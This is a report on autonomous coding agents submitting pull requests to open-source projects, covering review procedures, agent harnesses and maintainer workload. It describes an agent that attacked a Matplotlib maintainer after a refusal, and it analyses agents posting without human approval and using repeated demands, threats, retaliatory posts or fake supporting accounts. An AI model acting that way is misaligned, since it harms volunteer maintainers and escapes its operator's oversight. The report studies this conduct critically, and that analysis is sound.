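# Autonomous coding agents and open-source code review: workload, conflict and coercion

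## How open-source code review works and where coding agents enter it

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and redistribute the code. A project usually keeps its code in a public repository, most often on GitHub, and a small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, decides which changes to accept. Anyone else who wants a change proposes it in a pull request. During code review, the maintainers read the pull request, ask questions, and either merge it into the project's code or close it. Review catches bugs and lets maintainers decide what code they are willing to look after for years. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing code and running commands, now open pull requests too, and some reply to reviewers without a person approving each reply.

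### From issue to merge or closure

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, publishes its review procedure in detail. It is also the project where an agent attacked a maintainer who had refused its code. Suppose a user notices that Matplotlib draws an axis wrongly. She searches the issue tracker, a public list of reported bugs and requests, and opens a new issue if nobody has reported the fault. Under Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, maintainers do not assign issues. A contributor claims an issue by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the maintainers may close duplicates. So she makes her own complete copy of the repository (a fork), corrects the code there, adds a test, and submits the difference as a pull request. In the template, she explains why the change is necessary and why she solved the problem this way, and states whether she used AI.

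The project's automated tests then run on her change. Each test runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the expected one, so the tests show whether her fix has broken something that somebody thought to check. Other automatic checks cover spelling and formatting. Open Source Guides' *What does it mean to be a maintainer?*, part of a handbook for people who run or join projects, treats passing tests as a minimum standard. Tests can't determine whether the project wants the change, which is the first item on the reviewers' checklist in Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines*.

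Many people can comment on a pull request, but few can decide whether it is merged. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone who can read a repository can review its pull requests, which for a public project means anyone with an account. A reviewer can leave a comment, approve, or request changes. Where a project requires approvals from people with write or administrator permission, only their approvals count, and GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* adds that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. In Matplotlib, a code change needs two approvals from core developers and a documentation change needs one. If no second reviewer turns up for a code change, a core developer can notify all the others and merge it after a week if none of them asks for another review. The two-approval rule is meant to keep the project's direction consistent and catch accidents.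 It also means that persuading one maintainer, or wearing one down, will not normally get code into Matplotlib, a protection that a project with a single maintainer lacks.

Our user may also get no reply. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?* suggests one polite public reminder after a week, and Matplotlib invites one after a couple of days. If a reviewer requests changes, the user is supposed to make them or explain that she can't. If the maintainers close the pull request, she may ask why, but the decision is theirs.

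Two documents set the rules for this process. The contributing guide explains which changes the maintainers want, what tests they expect and when to follow up. It also makes it easier to refuse a change, since a maintainer can point to a criterion instead of judging a person. The code of conduct covers how people treat each other. Many projects adopt the same text, the Contributor Covenant, which prohibits insults, threats of harm, sharing someone's private information, and unnecessary personal attention after a clear request to stop. The Organization for Ethical Source, the nonprofit that maintains the text, reports in *Contributor Covenant 3.0* (2025) that thousands of communities have adopted the covenant, including Linux and nine of the ten largest open-source projects. A project's moderators can respond to a violation by talking privately with whoever is responsible, asking for an apology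 or imposing a ban. The first two responses assume there is someone a moderator can persuade or embarrass.

A contributor whose pull request isn't merged can still publish her code as a fork and develop it under the project's licence, which Open Source Guides recommend to people who disagree with a project's direction. A merge would also have given her the project's users and its maintainers' future work, but maintainers don't owe these to anyone. Open Source Guides credit the developer Solomon Hykes with the rule "No is temporary, yes is forever," meaning that maintainers can reconsider a refusal later but must keep a merged feature working.

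### What reviewers take for granted

Code review takes a lot of effort. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026), writing from the foundation behind the Zig programming language, says a maintainer could often make a change with less effort than it takes to help a stranger fix their version. Zig's maintainers try to coach newcomers anyway, because most of what contributors bring to a project comes in later pull requests, once they know the code and the core team trusts them. Cro calls this contributor poker because the maintainers bet on the person, and the first pull request matters mainly as a way to meet a new contributor.

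Reviewing a submitted change makes sense only if the contributor meets certain expectations, most of which projects long left unwritten. One is that contributors have tried the change themselves. LLVM, a large compiler project, has now put this in writing by requiring contributors to read and review everything a language model produced for them before asking anyone else to. Another is that contributors will answer questions. Open Source Guides call it bad form to open a pull request and walk away, and Cro expects contributors to stay responsible for a while after the merge, since some faults only show up later.

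Reviewers also hope that the contributor will learn something and come back. For this reason, many projects label easy tasks that aren't urgent as "good first issues" for newcomers to practise on. Matplotlib and LLVM refuse AI-generated fixes for these issues, even if the code is correct.

Finally, contributors have a reputation to lose. Contributions are public and people use them to build careers, so a contributor who wastes reviewers' time or behaves badly risks being remembered for it. In *Why I close PRs*, Geerling is willing to give up some control over a project's architecture, but only to people who have earned his trust over a long relationship. A maintainer interviewed in GitHub's *More than meets the pull request* (2023) used to accept nearly everything but has become much more cautious, especially about code from people they haven't talked with. These first-hand accounts and pieces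 of advice are good evidence of what reviewers count on, but only weak evidence of how often contributors live up to it.

For a long time, the effort of writing a patch helped maintainers identify committed contributors. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* recalls that someone who had subscribed to a mailing list, learned its customs and formatted a change correctly had probably engaged with the project, although the same effort kept many people out. LLVM's maintainers would often review any change, because posting one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. Today a person can generate a pull request in seconds, but reviewing it takes as long as before. LLVM uses the writer Nadia Eghbal's term "extractive contributions" for submissions that take more effort to review and merge than they are worth to the project. People sent these before language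 models existed, but a submission is now weaker evidence that the sender cares about the project.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces text. A coding agent combines a model with a program, called the harness, that runs the tools the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this process for one widely used agent. When asked to fix failing tests, the model may request a test run, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. Each result becomes input for the next step, and the loop continues until the model treats the task as complete. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type into a terminal. If the machine has GitHub's command-line program and a logged-in account, Claude Code can therefore open a pull request or post a comment.

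The model starts each session without the previous conversation, so the harness loads context from files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and the beginning of a file of notes from earlier sessions. During a long session it also compresses older material into a summary, and early instructions can get lost. An operator who wants to see every comment before it is posted should therefore put that rule in CLAUDE.md and, better still, enforce it through permissions. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the person. Claude Code can undo file edits but not actions on remote systems, such as posting a comment on GitHub.

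OpenClaw is software for running a personal agent around the clock. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the text files in which an operator describes the agent: SOUL.md sets its character, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, and MEMORY.md and daily logs record past events. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, a research group that runs such agents, explains that changing an agent's behaviour takes no programming because these files go directly into the model's prompt. If an operator writes "never back down" in SOUL.md, that sentence is in the prompt in every session, including the one in which a maintainer closes the agent's pull request.

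OpenClaw agents also act when nobody has written to them. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* says that by default the software runs the model every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login, to look for anything that needs attention. Messages from these runs go to no one unless the operator chooses a destination. A separate scheduler, covered in OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, starts jobs at set times, and OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* describes "standing orders" that give an agent permanent authority over a defined area of work. Together, these features allow an agent to find a reviewer's refusal among its notifications at night and answer it before its operator wakes up.

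### Three degrees of autonomy

Maintainers' complaints about "AI contributions" run together situations that differ a great deal for the reviewer.

In the mildest case, a person uses AI help. She prompts the model, checks the output and writes the next prompt. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* starts from this way of working. She understands the result, submits it under her own name and answers questions herself. Everything reviewers usually assume about a contributor can still be true of her.

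A person relaying an agent's output submits code he has barely read, pastes the reviewer's questions into the model and pastes its answers back. Cro reports pull requests whose senders denied using a language model until the many mistakes in the follow-up discussion showed that they had. LLVM objects that passing feedback to a model helps nobody grow. The reviewer believes she is teaching the contributor, but he is using her comments as prompts. Still, a named person sees each message before it goes out and can decide not to send it.

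An autonomous agent with its own account removes that last check. LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval, and Matplotlib bars bots and agents from commenting or opening issues or pull requests. Such an agent may well do better than a careless person at some of what reviewers want, because it can run the tests every time and reply within minutes. Its memory files also let it apply a correction to its next pull request. Reputation is a harder problem. GitHub requires a human to create each account and makes the holder responsible for what happens under it, but a reviewer may see only a username, and an operator nobody can identify loses little if the account gets a bad reputation.

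An agent can have its own account without being in this last position. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pull request that the coding agent Devin opened from a bot account at cal.com, a scheduling application. Devin claimed that the change cut a slow function's running time from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new performance test, a second maintainer approved, and the first merged the change 1.1 hours after the pull request was opened. Nobody reported re-running the measurement. But the description named the person who had requested the work and gave a cal.com address, so the reviewers could see whom to ask. Reviewers have no such contact when an uninvited agent has an anonymous operator. The same software can appear in any of these roles, depending on its permission settings and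 how closely somebody is watching it, and reviewers often cannot tell which role it is in.

### Conduct after a refusal

What a sender does once a maintainer has said no falls into five kinds:

- *Argument on the merits* offers reasons about the code. "Your timings used small arrays; here are the results for large ones."
- *Repeated demands* ask again and add nothing. "Any update? This should be merged," every day for two weeks after the maintainer closed the pull request.
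- *Coercive pressure* tries to obtain the decision by making refusal costly to the reviewer. "Reopen this by Friday or I publish a post about how you treat contributors."
- *Retaliation* harms the reviewer because of the refusal and offers no way to make it stop. The post appears, attacks the maintainer's character, and asks for nothing.
- *Deception* gives the reviewer false grounds for deciding. Three accounts that look like independent users praise the patch, and the sender controls all three.

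These definitions are based on what the sender does and how that affects the reviewer, so applying them to an agent doesn't require deciding whether a language model can bear a grudge.

Contributors can reasonably dispute a review because reviewers make mistakes and may not know something the contributor does. According to Open Source Guides, contributors can push back politely and ask for reasons, but shouldn't argue once the maintainers have decided. This advice is consistent if a closed pull request ends the discussion unless there is new evidence. A contributor could then comment once more to present a new benchmark or point out a misread line of code, but not to repeat an earlier argument.

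A request to merge becomes coercive when the reason given is what will happen to the reviewer rather than something about the code. One way to test a message is to remove every consequence for her personally and see what remains. The line about large arrays is unchanged, but only a demand remains of the line about Friday. By this test, announcing a fork is not coercive, even if it annoys the maintainers, because the licence lets anyone fork the code and the reviewer loses nothing she was owed. Public criticism of a decision and truthful complaints to the project's moderators about rude treatment are not coercive either. Any of these becomes pressure when the sender threatens the reviewer with it for refusing to merge.

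Repeated demands are hard to classify as coercion because they contain no threat, and a single reminder is polite. But every message takes some of a volunteer's time, and after enough of them, merging becomes the easiest way to make the messages stop. At that point persistence works as coercive pressure, whatever its tone. An agent on a 30-minute schedule can keep this up longer than a person because it doesn't tire of repeating itself.

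Retaliation can also coerce, because a maintainer considering a refusal may have read a post written in retaliation for an earlier one. A deceived reviewer, by contrast, may notice no harm to herself and believe throughout that she decided freely on good evidence. The usual rules cover deception unevenly. GitHub allows each person one free account. The Contributor Covenant forbids impersonating someone else and posing as someone else to escape a sanction, but this wording does not clearly cover inventing a person to support a patch.

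Maintainers can moderate conduct inside a pull request. McQuaid's *Kindly Closing Pull Requests* advises closing discussions that turn sour, and locking them if necessary to end the argument there. A lock does not stop someone from writing a blog post, emailing an employer, or creating a new account.

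## Studies of review between people: acceptance, rudeness and conflict

People refused each other's code, and sometimes quarrelled about it, long before coding agents took part. Researchers have studied the decisions through GitHub's records of which pull requests maintainers merged, and the quarrels through surveys and the text of messages. Agents can be judged against their findings on how often a refusal between people turns hostile, what causes the hostility, and how it usually ends.

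### Why maintainers merge some pull requests and refuse others

Gousios and colleagues found in 2014 that maintainers decide on most pull requests within a day, according to a summary by Qi and colleagues. The most important factor in their data was whether the change touched a part of the project that people were already working on.

In the same year, Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb studied how the sender's connections affect whether a pull request is merged, in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*. They collected all 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 active projects with at least three contributors each. Maintainers had merged 72% of these pull requests. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a merge varied with each feature of a pull request, holding the other measured features constant. The odds were 17% higher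 if the pull request included tests, and 187% higher if the sender followed the person who closed it, which means subscribing to news of that person's activity on GitHub.

These percentage increases in odds correspond to smaller increases in probability. A pull request that would otherwise have a 72% chance of being merged would have about a 75% chance with tests and about an 88% chance with the social tie. Competence probably explains some of the increase associated with the social tie, since people who follow a maintainer tend to know the project, and past records can't separate the effect of knowing the maintainers from that of knowing what they want. The measure of tests is also crude, because the researchers looked for the word "test" in the names of the changed files and folders.

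The sender's earlier activity in the project also raised the odds of acceptance, by 36% for each standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale). A standard deviation more comments lowered the odds by 55% for someone with an average history in the project and, by the fitted coefficients, by 48% for someone whose history was a standard deviation above average. Doubtful changes attract more comments in the first place, so this doesn't show that arguing causes refusal. But it gives a newcomer little reason to expect a long argument to succeed.

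Reviewers also react to who they think the sender is. Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, matched GitHub users' email addresses with public Google+ profiles to find the stated gender of 1.4 million people. Across about three million pull requests from 2010 to 2015, maintainers merged 78.7% of women's and 74.6% of men's. Among outsiders to a project the gap was smaller, at 62.1% for women and 60.7% for men. Women's changes were larger on average, so smaller changes don't explain their higher acceptance rate. But the advantage reversed for outsiders whom reviewers could recognise as women, as Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) note in their survey of earlier work in *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review*.

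Reviewers might therefore treat identical patches from a person and a declared agent differently, and an agent's complaint that a reviewer judged the sender instead of the code could be accurate. The reviewer would not necessarily be wrong to do so, because being an autonomous agent, unlike gender, bears on whether a contributor will answer questions next month or become a maintainer.

Contributors abandon many pull requests that maintainers have not refused. According to Qi and colleagues, a 2022 study by Li and colleagues found that the reason contributors gave most often was silence from the maintainers. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) found, in a hand-checked sample, that some gave up because they could not deal with the reviewers' comments, fix failing automated tests, or reconcile their change with newer code. Novices were more likely to give up, as were people whose pull requests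 had drawn more than three responses. Contributors also ignore some reviewers' comments, and *An Empirical Study of Overlooked Code Review Comments in OSS Projects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines those they neither answer nor act on.

### How researchers have measured hostility

Rudeness is harder to count than merges, and the three main studies went about it differently.

Egelman and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Google and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 1,317 completed the first part. They wanted to measure pushback, which they define as a perception of unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. About 600 authors rated a review of their own code. Once the researchers had weighted the sample to represent ordinary reviews, 2% of authors reported interpersonal conflict, 3% frustration, and 5% that the reviewer had held back approval for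 longer than necessary. Bad experiences add up over time, and 57% of developers reported at least one a quarter, though the survey didn't define "bad experience" and most of these were probably not personal conflicts. Google is a gentle setting because reviewers and authors are colleagues and nearly all the code they review is eventually merged. Egelman and colleagues expect pushback to be more common in open source.

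Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, studied the emails in which developers discussed rejected patches (proposed changes) to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers collected emails from the kernel's mailing list, where patches are reviewed, for January 2018 to March 2019. They compared the patches with the kernel's code history to find those that were never accepted, and drew a random sample. After removing threads that turned out to concern accepted patches, they had 262 threads containing 1,545 emails. One researcher labelled every sentence that carried a tone, such as humility, impatience or mocking. A second labelled the 191 emails in which the first had found such sentences. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, which is decent for a judgement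 of tone.

An email counted as uncivil if any sentence in it contained bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, a threat or vulgarity. By this definition, 112 emails, or 7%, were uncivil. The paper's headline figure, that two-thirds of "non-technical" emails were uncivil, excludes the 1,377 emails with no noticeable tone. So even in emails about rejected patches, on a list with a reputation for harshness, people mostly wrote about the code.

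None of these labels corresponds to coercive pressure. The closest is "threat", which Ferreira and colleagues found in only a few cases. In their example, the writer says that a proposal can't go ahead unless someone solves its problems. This condition is about the code, so it counts here as an argument on the merits.

In *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for toxicity in GitHub issues rather than pull requests. They defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave. An earlier estimate was 6 toxic issues per 1,000, which they consider too high, so a random sample would have contained almost none. They instead used a language classifier and searched for mentions of a "code of conduct", threads that maintainers had locked as "too heated", and deleted issues that survived in an archive. They read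 the results by hand and picked 100 toxic issues for close study. This sample is good evidence of the forms toxicity takes, but not of how common each form is across GitHub.

Only 82 of the 494 issues that the classifier flagged and the researchers then read were toxic. Part of the difficulty is developers' language, in which "kill" usually means stopping a program. An unreasonable demand, meanwhile, may contain no rude words. Context matters too. At a Linux conference, Ferreira and colleagues showed 22 participants an email that two automatic tools had rated negative, and half of those who judged it called it civil. The recipient, who was in the room, explained that the sender was a co-worker of 20 years and not a native English speaker. In *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues have tried to improve detection by combining methods developed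 for open-source issues with those developed for Google's reviews.

Newer studies differ on which forms of toxicity are most common, probably in part because they used different detection methods. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran a classifier trained on developers' language over comments from 2,828 projects and checked 600 comments by hand. Profanity was the most frequent form, followed by trolling and insults. Miller and colleagues had found mainly insults, entitlement and arrogance, and about half of their cases contained no swearing. A classifier detects swear words more easily than a polite sentence that treats a volunteer as an employee. Miller and colleagues' hand-read sample is therefore more useful for studying pressure on maintainers, though it is very small.

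Apart from the survey at Google, all this evidence on hostility comes from public text. Maintainers and authors can delete comments, and people who quietly leave after reading an insult write nothing that can be counted. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) also points out that harsh language is only one form of conflict. A more serious gap for this report is that none of these datasets would include a rejected contributor's message to a maintainer's employer or an attack on her on a personal blog.

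### What sets it off

Refusals without a reason are a recurring trigger of conflict. In the Linux emails, some developers became uncivil after a quick or unexplained rejection. One complained that a maintainer had turned down 146 suggestions "so easily". At Google, requests for changes without a justification were among the likely causes of pushback, and some code authors guessed that the reviewer wanted material for a promotion or was still fighting an old dispute. Authors were more charitable about silence and tended to attribute it to circumstances.

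Like a person, an agent that gets no reason for a reviewer's decision could make up a story about the reviewer's motives. A language model can write a plausible one without feeling slighted. A stated reason at least gives the agent something about the code to respond to.

Delay annoys people more often than rudeness does. Google developers volunteered 210 reviews that had gone badly, and marked 68 for excessive delay and 45 for confrontational comments. Egelman and colleagues could partly predict negative feelings about a review from logs of the reviewers' time, the authors' time and the number of rounds of comments. Where all three were unusually high, 49% of authors reported at least one of five negative feelings, compared with 7% where none was. The number of rounds seems to matter most, because reviews that took both people a long time but needed few rounds were no worse than ordinary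 ones. Consistent with this, Sarker and colleagues report that open-source projects that resolve more of their issues have less toxicity, although hostile threads may also be harder to resolve.

This frustration depends on human feelings about waiting and about redoing work one thought was finished. But an agent can send reminders without being frustrated if it has a schedule and a note that the pull request is unfinished.

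Miller and colleagues consider entitlement the form of toxicity most particular to open source. In 25 of their 100 issues, someone made demands as if they had a contract with the project or had paid for the software. Often the person could not get the software to work, or maintainers had closed an issue the person considered unresolved. One user who had waited too long for an answer opened a second issue to ask "did you miss my comment or what?" For *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, Imran and Sarker (2025) read 203 discussions of bug reports, 81 of them toxic. They consider such reports prone to hostility because they are about problems and emotions run high. Maintainers see so many entitled complaints that fabricated ones, like those in the pressure campaign before the xz backdoor (malicious code hidden in a compression tool), can pass for genuine.

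If an operator tells an agent to get a patch merged, the agent has a reason to treat every refusal as an obstacle. Its messages may then read much like those of an entitled user, even if it does not believe that anyone owes it a merge.

Some technical disagreements turn into disputes over status. One user argued with a project's owner about support for Windows XP and ended by questioning the owner's ability as a system administrator. A member of another project answered a critic by pointing out that the critic's favoured project had fewer stars (GitHub's bookmarks) than his own comment had thumbs-down. Developers at Google complained of code owners who used their position to force unnecessary changes. Disputes like these involve people's pride and careers. An agent has neither in the ordinary sense, but its persona file may describe it as an expert who deserves to be heard, which gives it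 a status to defend.

The evidence on outside audiences is thin. In 31 of the issues that Miller and colleagues read, the hostility concerned politics or beliefs about open source, including dislike of Microsoft, rather than a technical fault. They contrast GitHub with Reddit, where members of one community sometimes flood another with hostile posts, and see no sign that this is widespread on GitHub. When developers at Google whose code was under review brought in a manager or an expert, it was usually to calm things down. Developers who had taken no part in a review noticed trouble in much the same places as the code's author did, but they could read the whole exchange, while readers of an angry blog post may know only one side of it. Of the mechanisms here, appealing to an audience depends least on the sender's feelings, because it only takes a public post.

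### Who attacks whom, and what happens next

The direction of hostility that researchers find depends on where they look. The Google survey was designed to detect what reviewers do to authors. In later work at Google, *The pushback effects of race, ethnicity, gender, and age in code review* (Murphy-Hill, Jaspan and colleagues, 2022) found that White, male and younger engineers receive less pushback than others. The paper estimates that pushback related to these differences takes up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at Google.

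In the Linux sample, maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails. But more maintainers than developers sent such emails, and the average number per person did not differ significantly between the two groups. Maintainers were mostly irritated by the proposed solution (72 sentences), breaches of the community's conventions (56) and poor code (40), while developers more often reacted to the feedback they got. Of the 58 people who sent uncivil emails, 54 also sent civil or purely technical ones.

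Most of the toxic comments that Miller and colleagues sampled from GitHub's issue trackers came from outside the project. People who regularly report problems but have published no code wrote 39 of them, and experienced developers from other projects wrote 16. Another 13 came from new accounts, so anonymous newcomers wrote only a minority. Project members wrote 19, usually in answer to a demand or complaint. The remaining accounts had mostly been deleted.

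Incivility was more common during arguments in the emails Ferreira and colleagues studied, although they conclude that they found no evidence of a link because almost half of the uncivil emails came from threads without an argument. In threads where two people disagreed and gave reasons, 17% of emails were uncivil, compared with 4% elsewhere. Most emails in those disputes were still civil or technical.

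Most uncivil emails did not draw uncivil replies. After the 86 from maintainers, the developer dropped the discussion or the patch in 24 cases, accepted the criticism in 19, continued a civil discussion in 18, and replied uncivilly in 10. After the 26 from developers, maintainers stopped replying in 6 cases and replied uncivilly in 5. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that developers hold back because maintainers have power over their patches. Interviewees at Google described quieter reactions, such as asking a teammate for advice or never again sending code to the same reviewer.

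The Linux study recorded no retaliation outside the thread, but the researchers looked only at the next email. The data do show that people often walk away after an unpleasant exchange, which limits the conflict. They may be hurt or have better things to do. An autonomous agent has no free time to protect and will stop only if its model or its instructions lead it to. The maintainer still has ordinary human reactions, so they can be distressed by an exchange with an agent that may lack a person's restraint.

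### Codes of conduct and moderation

*Constructive Code Review* treats conflict as a natural part of review, where people criticise each other's work, and argues that teams can benefit from it if they manage it well. Maintainers need to know which responses to conflict work, but the evidence on that is weaker than the evidence on what causes it.

In 58 of the 100 issues that Miller and colleagues studied, maintainers or others tried to discuss the problem behind the toxic comment. The discussion became constructive in 32 cases and produced more toxicity in 19. Such discussions take volunteers' time, though, and maintainers' own accounts connect this work with burnout. In 21 issues somebody invoked the code of conduct, after which the offender usually stopped posting. A few objected, and the project banned one who said he would change neither his language nor his tone. Locking the issue also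 usually ended the matter, though some people opened a new one, typically with another toxic comment.

These results have no comparison group. Some offenders would have stopped anyway, and the researchers found part of their sample by searching for locked threads and for the phrase "code of conduct", so both responses are overrepresented. Ferreira and colleagues chose a period that included the adoption of Linux's code of conduct but didn't compare emails from before and after it. In Miller and colleagues' sample, four of the 19 toxic comments written by project members came from projects that had a code. None of these studies tests whether adopting a code reduces hostility.

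Miller and colleagues cite a clearer result from Reddit for comparison. After the site banned several toxic communities, more of their members left than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. However, banning a whole community is a much stronger measure than linking to a document, and hate speech is rare on GitHub. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier research by Huang and colleagues that compared several ways of responding to open-source conflicts. Of these, which included clearing up misunderstandings and offering encouragement, only suggesting a concrete technical alternative reduced the harm.

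*Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Damevski and colleagues, 2025) studies how to forecast which GitHub conversations will turn toxic. Such warnings might help maintainers step in early. But a forecasting model trained on conversations between people may fail on an agent that stays polite while it keeps making demands.

Of these measures, locks and bans carry over to agents most directly, because they work on an account whether a person or an agent uses it. Quoting a code of conduct relies on the offender caring what others think. An agent might still comply, since the quoted rule becomes part of its input, but we can't learn how often from studies of people. Miller and colleagues also suggest that platforms could count warnings across projects and ban users who collect too many. For agents, the platform would need to count warnings against the operator, who could otherwise open a new account.

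## Maintainers' workload: surveys, first-hand accounts and a simple model

In many projects, the same few volunteers review code and calm the disputes that arise from it, and both take time. Surveys give a rough idea of how much time these volunteers have and how many consider quitting, and maintainers' own accounts describe how AI submissions have affected their work. Their workload matters for coercion because repeated demands work best on someone who badly needs the demands to stop.

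### Pay, hours and quitting

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 survey of 437 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to look after packages its customers relied on (Tidelift 2024). Forty-five percent had more than ten years' experience (Lippert, *Many open source maintainers quit*). Sixty percent called themselves unpaid hobbyists, 24% earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it. Sixty-one percent of the unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of the paid ones (Grams 2024, *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). A solo maintainer has no colleague to back up a refusal or take over an unpleasant thread.

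Unpaid maintainers also have little time. According to Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands*, Tidelift's 2023 report found that only 7% of them spent more than 20 hours a week on their projects, compared with 81% of professionals. Tidelift considers this clear evidence that paying maintainers increases the time they spend on maintenance. It may, but people who already put in long hours are probably also more likely to get paid.

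In 2024, 22% of respondents had quit maintaining a project and another 38% had considered it, almost the same as the 22% and 36% in the previous survey. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, which presents that earlier survey, lists the reasons people gave: 54% had other priorities in life or work, 51% had lost interest, and 44% were experiencing burnout. Both surveys came before coding agents were in wide use, so agents did not create the problem.

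The psychologist Miranda Heath, in *Burnout in Open Source*, describes how burnout can begin. Someone shares a tool they built for themselves, it becomes popular, and users send many requests, some of which feel like demands. The developer tries to answer them all in their free time. Heath's study is small and can show how people burn out, but not how many do. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, she reviewed the academic literature, analysed 57 texts from open-source communities and talked to seven developers.

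Nineteen percent of respondents to Tidelift's survey received income from Tidelift, far more than one would expect among maintainers in general, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that pay helps. People who had left open source altogether were also unlikely to answer, so the survey probably understates how many maintainers quit.

Even in 2024, 64% of respondents said they would be less willing to review and accept a contribution if they knew it came from an AI coding tool, though about half used such tools themselves. In Sonar's *AI-based coding tools are thriving, and maintainers have some valid concerns* (2024), one maintainer worries about becoming "the gate for reviewing tons of automatically generated pull requests." Another says GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, revived their interest in their own projects.

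### What changed as AI submissions spread

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other projects, published a newer survey in October 2026. It had 234 respondents, some of them contributors rather than maintainers. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) notes that the foundation recruited them through its newsletters, social media and partners, including the software company Red Hat, which sponsored the report. Among maintainers, 59% reported more incoming contributions. On projects with more than 50 contributors, 69% did, and 64% said reviews now take longer. Their most common concern was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%), although a gap that small could be chance in part of a small sample. The widely reported estimate that a quarter of incoming pull requests are AI slop is based on guesses by 111 people.

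Most maintainers (71%) also said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that people who use AI estimate that it cuts their review time by more than 40%. Reviews can still take a long time to finish, since a reviewer who handles each change faster may have a longer queue.

Project records offer a partial check on survey answers. The preview version of GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, officially supported five programming languages. *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares how activity changed in those languages and in others across 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft. Projects in the supported languages received about 4% more pull requests, and each pull request needed 2.4% more rework after submission.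 Less experienced contributors accounted for most of the growth. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes) of their own.

The percentages are weak evidence about volunteers dealing with agents today, because Copilot in 2021 suggested code while a person typed, and many maintainers of Microsoft's projects work for the company. Studies also disagree about the drop in experienced developers' own output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), an earlier study of Copilot, found that core developers contributed 6.1% more code, but that their coordination time also rose by 6.7%. Both studies suggest that when writing code gets easier, experienced people spend more effort dealing with other people's code.

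### What maintainers describe

Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules in cloud systems, once found that 20 pull requests had arrived in 15 minutes. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, published some of their reactions. One maintainer wrote, "Just seeing this number is discouraging enough." The maintainers also asked each other whether the changes were any good and whether bots had made them.

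Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, describes a year of growing overload in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026). Some contributors sent ten or more pull requests in a day, but he finds the replies worse than the volume. When he comments on a pull request, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI answer within minutes. He learns little from these exchanges, doubts that the contributors learn much either, and points out that he could prompt a model himself. Meanwhile, he often takes weeks to get back to long-standing contributors, and large projects he cares about advance more slowly than he would like. He blames part of the delay on his own habit of starting too many things at once.

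Some maintainers mind losing contact with people more than losing time. At the EuroPython conference in 2026, pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific Python software, held a discussion of more than two hours with fifteen maintainers. Wasser (2026) writes in *When the Human Disappears* that the organisers expected to hear about review time, but the conversation kept returning to the loss of human connection. Many maintainers enjoy helping someone get a fix merged and teaching them along the way. Losing that is serious for people who mostly don't do the work for money. In two older surveys discussed in the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*, respondents consistently ranked learning, creative work and making an impact above pay.

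Maintainers' uncertainty about whether a person or an AI wrote something can also hurt contributors. One maintainer in the group told a contributor that their text looked AI-written, but the contributor had written it themselves the night before.

Miguel de Icaza gives a more hopeful account of maintaining SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows, in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026). He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way. The early AI fixes he saw, mostly in other people's copies of the project, patched symptoms and were not worth merging, but over the past year the fixes have become roughly right. Users who would once have sent a bug report, which he might fix if he had a free evening, now often send a working change. Before reading a patch closely, he runs it through AI reviews from two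 companies, which find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. If the sender disappears, he can finish the work himself. He still complains of people who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces.

*AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) reports on WP Document Revisions, a WordPress plugin that Ben Balter started in 2011 and had nearly abandoned. He made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024. By early November 2026, the project had 756 commits for the year, 478 of them by AI agents working for him. Balter read every change and says that review now takes him minutes instead of evenings.

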